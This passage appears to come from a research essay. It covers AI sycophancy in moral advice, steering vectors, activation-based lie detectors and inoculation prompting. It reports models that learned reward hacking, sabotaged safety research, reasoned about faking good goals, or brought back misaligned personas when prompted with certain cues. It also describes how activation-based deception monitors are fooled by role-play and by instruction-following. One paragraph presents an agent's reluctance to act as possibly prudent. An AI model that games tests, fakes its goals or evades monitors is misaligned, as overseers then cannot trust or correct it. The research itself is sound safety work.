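| The user raised a relevant new point | Yes | It moved by up to 0.66 on average in everyday dilemmas |
| The user stated an opinion | No | The Gemini and GPT models moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 on average; Claude did not move significantly |
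| The arguments came in the other order | No | It reversed in 13% to 22% of cases |
| The arguments came in two messages, not one | No | It reversed in 10% to 24% of cases |

The first two rows are encouraging, and a clear improvement on the inflexible models of 2022. In one dilemma, a guest at a resort wonders whether to expose unethical practices there. If the model was in favour, the user might add that there was no WiFi and that they were leaving in two hours. But a distraction like the weather is easy to ignore. In a harder test, the user would object to the model's advice with a point that sounds relevant but isn't. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much the models were responding to the new point and how much they were giving in to a user who disagreed.

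In the dilemmas about AI agents, Claude's judgements changed little when a new point favoured acting (by 0.15 on average), though Claude still responded to points against acting. Tennant and colleagues treat this as a limit on its responsiveness. It could also be reasonable caution, because someone who wants an AI agent to do something drastic has a motive to invent reasons for it, and wrongly declining is often easier to correct than wrongly acting.

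The effect of the user's opinion was small on average but reached 1.5 points in some cases, which is most of the scale's range. After the user stated an opinion, the models were also more likely to offer arguments that would let the user go ahead with a clear conscience. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. It is harder for a user to notice than a changed verdict, because each argument may be sensible on its own.

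The order of the arguments mattered mainly when they came in separate messages, where models gave more weight to the later one. This is partly excusable, because a person who raises an objection after hearing some advice may be hinting that it worries them. The excuse is weak if the advice concerns someone else's interests, such as whether to tell a car buyer about a fault. Some of the reversals may also be noise, because a model can give different answers to identical questions and Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once. But noise would not consistently favour the later argument, so it can't explain the whole effect.

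### A direction for sensitivity to context

Behaviour alone leaves open why a model changed its answer, so some researchers look at its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a text. Sauter and Schirmer did this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded its activations *h* at the end of each original dilemma and at the end of each variation, and subtracted one from the other:

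u = h(variation) − h(original)

Most of what the two texts have in common cancels out, which leaves the effect of the added context. They then averaged these differences over about a hundred dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the context had made the model more willing to break the rule and none to those in which it had not. The result is a direction *s* in the space of possible activations. To steer the model, they added a multiple of it while the model was answering:

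new h = h + α × s

and rescaled the result to its original length. On 32 dilemmas they had held back, a positive α made the model respond more strongly to all three variations, and a negative α made it respond less. Steering reduced its scores on general tests by 1 to 3 percentage points. Instructing the model in words to emphasise the context had a weaker effect than the strongest steering, but an instruction to ignore stated consequences worked better.

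Sauter and Schirmer's direction for contextual sensitivity may just be a direction for breaking rules, because they built it only from cases in which context made the model more willing to break one. With a strongly negative α, the average shift fell below zero, so the model was stricter with the added context than without it. Removing the influence of the context should have brought the shift only to zero, although they may have subtracted too much. Cases in which context makes an act worse, such as lying to a newcomer at Diplomacy, would be a better test. Increasing the direction should make the model condemn that lie more firmly if the direction controls sensitivity to context, but tolerate it more if the direction controls rule-breaking.

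### Signals of lying and wrongness

Other researchers have looked for signals of lying or wrongness that a monitor could read from a model's activations. Some evidence suggests that models represent different kinds of lie differently. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found that a simple boundary in a small model's activations separates white lies from malicious ones, and that they could steer each kind separately. But white lies and malicious lies tend to occur in different conversations, so the boundary might partly reflect the topic. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports directions for several basic kinds of moral concern that line up with human judgments.

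The closest experiment to a lie in a game used "opposite day", when everyone gives the opposite of the true answer. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues first found a direction in the model Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, and another that separated ethical from unethical answers. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, so it was following the instruction. The answers also switched sides along both directions, with false answers now represented as true and unethical answers as ethical.

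Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the directions tracked which answer the model represented as appropriate, which is normally the true one. The model's knowledge of science and ethics had probably not changed. The researchers therefore looked for a direction that separated true from false answers both normally and on opposite day. This direction still reversed during long role-plays, such as one in which the model claimed to be conscious, but only for questions on the role-play's topic. It changed much less after a science fiction story that was clearly presented as fiction. A monitor that relied on such a direction might work on fiction but fail when a user gradually drew the model into a role.

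*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar confusion in many earlier lie detectors built from activations. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. Most of the detectors rated "[11]", which is wrong but follows the formatting instruction, as more truthful than "(13)". They had learned to detect whether the model followed instructions, which usually goes with honesty in their training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues built a better detector by adding examples in which the instruction was to answer falsely.

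Researchers also have to decide how a detector should classify false statements made in a game or a role. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model playing a conspiracy theorist as lying, because a user might believe the falsehoods whatever the model's reason for producing them. Under Fallis's definition, the model might not be lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same question about falsehoods that a model knowingly tells in role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a detector that flagged harmless fiction as deceptive, and suggests that it may also have treated honesty as deceptive when a role, such as that of a company spokesperson, called for a lie.

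None of these studies compares a harmful lie with a lie in a game. A fair comparison would use the same false sentence, such as "My fleet will stay in port", and change only whether the hearer had agreed to be lied to. If a model approved of the lie in the game but its internal signal of wrongness stayed strong, it would seem to represent the lie's badness as outweighed by other considerations. If the signal faded, the model would seem to represent the game as disabling that badness. But a signal that tracked only disobedience would also fade, because the game permits the lie. Researchers would therefore also need to test a case in which a user orders the model to lie to a newcomer who has not agreed to the game. Only a signal of wrongness should be strong in that case, since the model would be obeying the user.

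## Whether a permission learned in one setting stays there

People who learn to bluff at Diplomacy do not usually start lying outside the game, but language models can carry what they learn in one setting into others where it is wrong. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly much more widely.

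A developer can permit bad conduct during training, much as Diplomacy players permit lies. The model may then learn the conduct without getting worse in other ways, but the permission is useful only if the model doesn't carry the conduct into settings where it isn't permitted.

### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means gaming the test that grades a task instead of doing the task. They gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a good grade. The model learned to cheat and also became willing to sabotage AI safety research. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its answers about how to fake good ones.

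Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this spread by 75 to 90%, though the model still cheated. One version encouraged cheating on the grounds that it would help the researchers understand their training tasks. A milder version, which said only that the request was unusual and that the task was just to make the grading script pass, worked about as well. Strict prohibitions had the opposite effect, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Perhaps a model that earns rewards by cheating against orders learns to disobey as well as to cheat. Anthropic now uses permissions of this kind in training Claude.

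The researchers compare their result with Mafia, a party game in which some players have to lie about who they are. If a friend lies to us during the game, we learn nothing about how honest she is elsewhere. Similarly, a well-behaved model might cheat when it has permission. The researchers think that models learn to associate cheating with worse conduct from their initial training text, and that the permission breaks this association.

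Permission to reward hack resembles permission to lie in the game Mafia. Mafia players agree to let others deceive them, and the developer who permits reward hacking is also the one whose test the model games. The comparison suits insecure code less well, because a developer cannot consent on behalf of the people who will run the code. A model that understood why Mafia players may lie might therefore give little weight to a developer's permission to write insecure code.

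### Why a request can limit what a model learns

This technique is known as inoculation prompting. Two groups introduced it in 2025 in papers with the same main title: Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting* (Daniel Tan, not the Tan who wrote about preferences and social roles). It works roughly as follows:

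1. A developer has training examples that teach something useful but also contain bad conduct, such as programs that cheat.
2. The developer adds an instruction to each example that asks for the bad conduct.
3. The model would already cheat to some extent if told to, so the examples now surprise it less.
4. Training changes a model more when the examples surprise it more, so it now has less need to change the model's general character.
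5. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model, which then behaves much better than it would have without the inoculation.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example came with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish without them. They also found that a single instruction describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. Instructions that did not mention the bad conduct failed, even when otherwise worded similarly.

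Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompting against cheating on code, agreeing with users' mistakes in maths, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and writing toxic replies. In one test, every training example was a program that cheated, yet with two of their four instructions the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. Results on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, are less encouraging. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the technique rarely led models to correct a user's false claim, so a model can learn to agree less without becoming more helpful.

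Wichers and colleagues also offer a simple model of the effect. In simplified notation:

change without the instruction = k × (R − E)

Here R is how often the model misbehaves under the instruction after training, and E is how often it did so before training. k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model lies in 10% of the letters it writes, and the training examples would raise this to 90%. If an instruction to lie already makes it lie in 82% of letters, training under that instruction adds only 8 percentage points. Even if all 8 points carry over, the model will lie in 18% of letters without the instruction.

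The formula predicts that the best instructions are those that produce the most bad conduct before training. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, the correlation between an instruction's effectiveness and the bad conduct it produced before training was at least 0.57. In the fifth, the model followed instructions so poorly that none of them made it cheat, yet they still worked as inoculations. If the formula is right, they could have worked only because k was small.

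Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more general account, which they call explaining away. Ideal training on a reward changes the probability *p* of an answer *y* like this:

log p(y) after = log p(y) before + (1/β) × Σ log cᵢ(y) + constant

Each cᵢ measures how far the answer shows one of the qualities that the reward favours, and β limits how far training can move the model. Suppose β is 1 and the highest-scoring letters are both persuasive and dishonest, with persuasiveness adding 2 to the sum and dishonesty adding 3. Training then has to add 5 to the log probability of such a letter. If an instruction to lie already adds 3, training only has to add the 2 for persuasiveness, and the model keeps only that 2 when the instruction is removed.

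This assumes that the qualities are independent, which they often aren't. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, while instructing it to be playful. It learned neither quality, presumably because an instruction to be playful also makes answers more empathetic. An instruction to lie could likewise stop a model from learning to be persuasive, if its lies were already persuasive.

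### Two ways to get the same result

An instruction can also keep bad conduct out of ordinary conversations without explaining anything. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a post from February 2026, point out that if every training example begins with the same arbitrary phrase, the model may show what it learned only when it sees that phrase again. They call this conditionalization. In the formula, it means that k is small. The figures for lying letters show how it can imitate successful inoculation:

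| Instruction during training | Lies with it before training | k | Lies without it after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 | 90% |
| A request to lie | 82% | 1 | 18% |
| An irrelevant phrase | 10% | 0.1 | 18% |

After training, the last two models both lie in 18% of ordinary letters, and in 90% if the developer restores the instruction or the phrase. But training hardly changed the model given the instruction, which already lied when asked to, while the model given the phrase has learned to lie whenever it sees that phrase, even though the phrase has nothing to do with lying.

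Riché and Warncke examined seven setups and concluded that conditionalization can make inoculation look better than it is. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next reduced the problem, so the model showed more of what the developer wanted it to learn, but also more of the bad conduct.

A model that has learned why a setting permits an act should recognise the permission in other words, notice when an instruction forbids the act, and do only what the permission covers. A model that has only tied the act to a cue may perform it in response to a few familiar words, whatever they mean.

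Successful inoculation does not require understanding either. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, by Wichers and colleagues, someone who appears to have worked on the project says the original theory was about matching the instructions to the rewarded behaviour. This person now thinks the technique works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training does not strengthen its tendency to cheat. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) supports this view. Its method attaches a small set of extra weights that produce the bad conduct during training and removes them afterwards, without using any permission. On average this suppressed the conduct better than an instruction did, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. The Mafia comparison may therefore describe the result of inoculation better than its cause.

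### When the misbehaviour comes back

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for a model that behaves well on standard questions but misbehaves broadly when a prompt resembles its training. This can happen without any permission. They trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 25% when the prompt asked for a format like that of the coding examples.

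In one set of training examples, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. GPT-4.1 seemed well behaved after training on these examples, but when questions had a similar educational framing, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The framing included a statement that the answer would contain no deliberate errors, so a model that had understood the permission to write insecure code should not have applied it. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, hardly showed the effect.

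It can be hard to predict which cues will bring a behavior back. In another experiment, the training examples gave a model the persona of Adolf Hitler, which it adopted in 31% of answers to a question about its name. Inoculation almost eliminated this in most training runs, but when the researchers restored the inoculation instruction, the persona returned in nearly every answer. In some runs it also returned after instructions with the opposite meaning, or unrelated ones that shared a few words with the original. With a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

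In the experiment most like lying in a game, researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions. Another model had written these answers under an instruction to answer trivia wrongly on purpose, as if playing a game, and to answer everything else accurately. When the researchers restored the instruction and asked questions unrelated to trivia, 18.4% of the answers were misaligned. This suggests that bad behavior spread beyond the trivia questions where the instruction permitted wrong answers.

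Some results are more favourable to inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three small models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and that some of the protection remained even when the instruction was restored. If inoculation had only tied the bad conduct to the instruction, restoring the instruction should have removed all of the protection.

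### Why Anthropic's results look better

The results of Dubiński and colleagues are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's figure of 75 to 90% comes from tests without the permission, whereas conditional misalignment appears when something like the permission returns. Dubiński and colleagues also think, for three reasons, that Anthropic's form of training leaves less conditional misalignment.

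In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself under the permission. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia. When they restored the instruction that gave permission, 11.6% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Instructions with similar wording or the opposite meaning no longer had any effect. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. After adding a permission to finished answers and training on those, Anthropic had itself found misalignment, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent.

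This may also explain a difference that Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, has noticed. General permissions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones for training on finished examples. If a model cheats under a general permission during reinforcement learning, that permission was clearly enough to produce the cheating. But the same permission might never have led the model to cheat in the way shown in someone else's example.

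Second, Anthropic's models reason in writing before they answer. When Dubiński and colleagues included such reasoning in the trivia examples, misalignment under the restored instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. When they deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it, misalignment still fell to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only about 3 of the 15 percentage points. They suggest that the reasoning acts as a further explanation, since it may note that the user wants a wrong answer. If so, the 3-point difference is evidence that giving a model the reason for an act helps to confine the act to its setting.

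Finally, cheating on a test is less harmful than writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates an act with bad character. People might react the same way, because "it was only a game" is a better excuse for a bluff than for poisoning someone. No one has tested these explanations directly yet, since Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning.

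### A permission tied to an invented word

The words in an ordinary instruction turn up in many other prompts, which may be why its effect leaks into other settings. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by inventing a new token (a unit of text) that the model had never seen. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special research mode, which the token names, and behave well everywhere else. According to the documents, the mode lets researchers study unsafe behaviour. They then trained the model to give risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a prompt saying that it was in this mode.

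Without the token, the model's average misalignment outside the subjects of its training was 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a model that had not read the documents. The model that had read them also kept harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German. Documents of this kind also influenced later learning in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which found that two models can adopt different values after identical training if they first read different descriptions of how they should behave.

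But the new token did not confine the permission to the research mode. When a prompt without the token put the model in a mode with an ordinary name related to the research mode, misalignment outside the trained subjects rose from 0.17 to between 0.27 and 0.37. The same prompts had almost no effect before the training on risky advice, so that training must have created the connection. In a reinforcement learning version of the experiment, prompts saying that the model was not in the special mode often failed to stop the misbehaviour. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the boundary depends more on the token itself than on its meaning in context.

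O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the misbehaviour in the documents with harmless topics, such as a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking. These versions reduced misalignment too, but usually by less, and they failed in reinforcement learning. So the benefit probably came partly from the documents' descriptions of unsafe conduct and partly from merely having a special mode. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked as well as or better than the invented token in most comparisons, and the token method did not work reliably in a smaller model from the same family.

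### What the cues have in common

If prompts with opposite meanings can both bring back bad behavior, a prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) examined the model's hidden states instead. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad advice with an inoculation instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the instruction restored.

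Kwon and colleagues then tried many other prompts. For each prompt *t*, they recorded the model's activations *h* just before it began to answer each of a set of questions *q*, and compared them with its average activations μ on the training examples:

similarity(t) = average over q of cos( h(q, t), μ )

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Prompts with a higher cosine revived more of the bad conduct, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. Similarity between the prompts' texts was a weaker predictor (0.67 and 0.51). The gap was wider when the suppressed habit was writing in capitals, with correlations of at least 0.90 for activations and slightly negative correlations for text.

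This suggests that the models respond to a state that a prompt puts them in, not just to particular words. But that state need not amount to understanding the permission. A model that understood it would presumably distinguish an instruction to do something from an instruction not to, whereas these activations might reflect only the subject the two share. Unlike Sauter and Schirmer, who changed a model's activations directly to make it more or less sensitive to context, Kwon and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they cannot say whether the similarity causes the misbehaviour.

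### Training a model to ignore the cue

One remedy is consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answers when irrelevant parts of a prompt change. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to three models that had undergone inoculation. They collected each model's answers without the inoculation instruction, then trained it to give those answers with the instruction restored. Misalignment under the instruction fell to nearly zero, and indirect or reworded versions lost most of their effect. Each test used only eight questions with five answers each, so it could easily miss a misalignment rate of a few percent.

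The method depends on the model behaving well when the cue is absent. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misalignment. A developer also has to know roughly which cue to train against, which is harder if the bad examples entered the training data by accident.

Consistency training also removes the permission instead of teaching the model where it applies. This is fine for reward hacking, because an assistant should not cheat on tests after training. In Diplomacy it would be a mistake, because an agreement to allow lies changes what a player may do. A model that learned to ignore the agreement would either refuse to bluff or lie to newcomers as well. A developer would also need training examples in which the setting should change the answer, such as the same promise about a fleet made to an experienced rival and to someone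 who expects promises to be kept.
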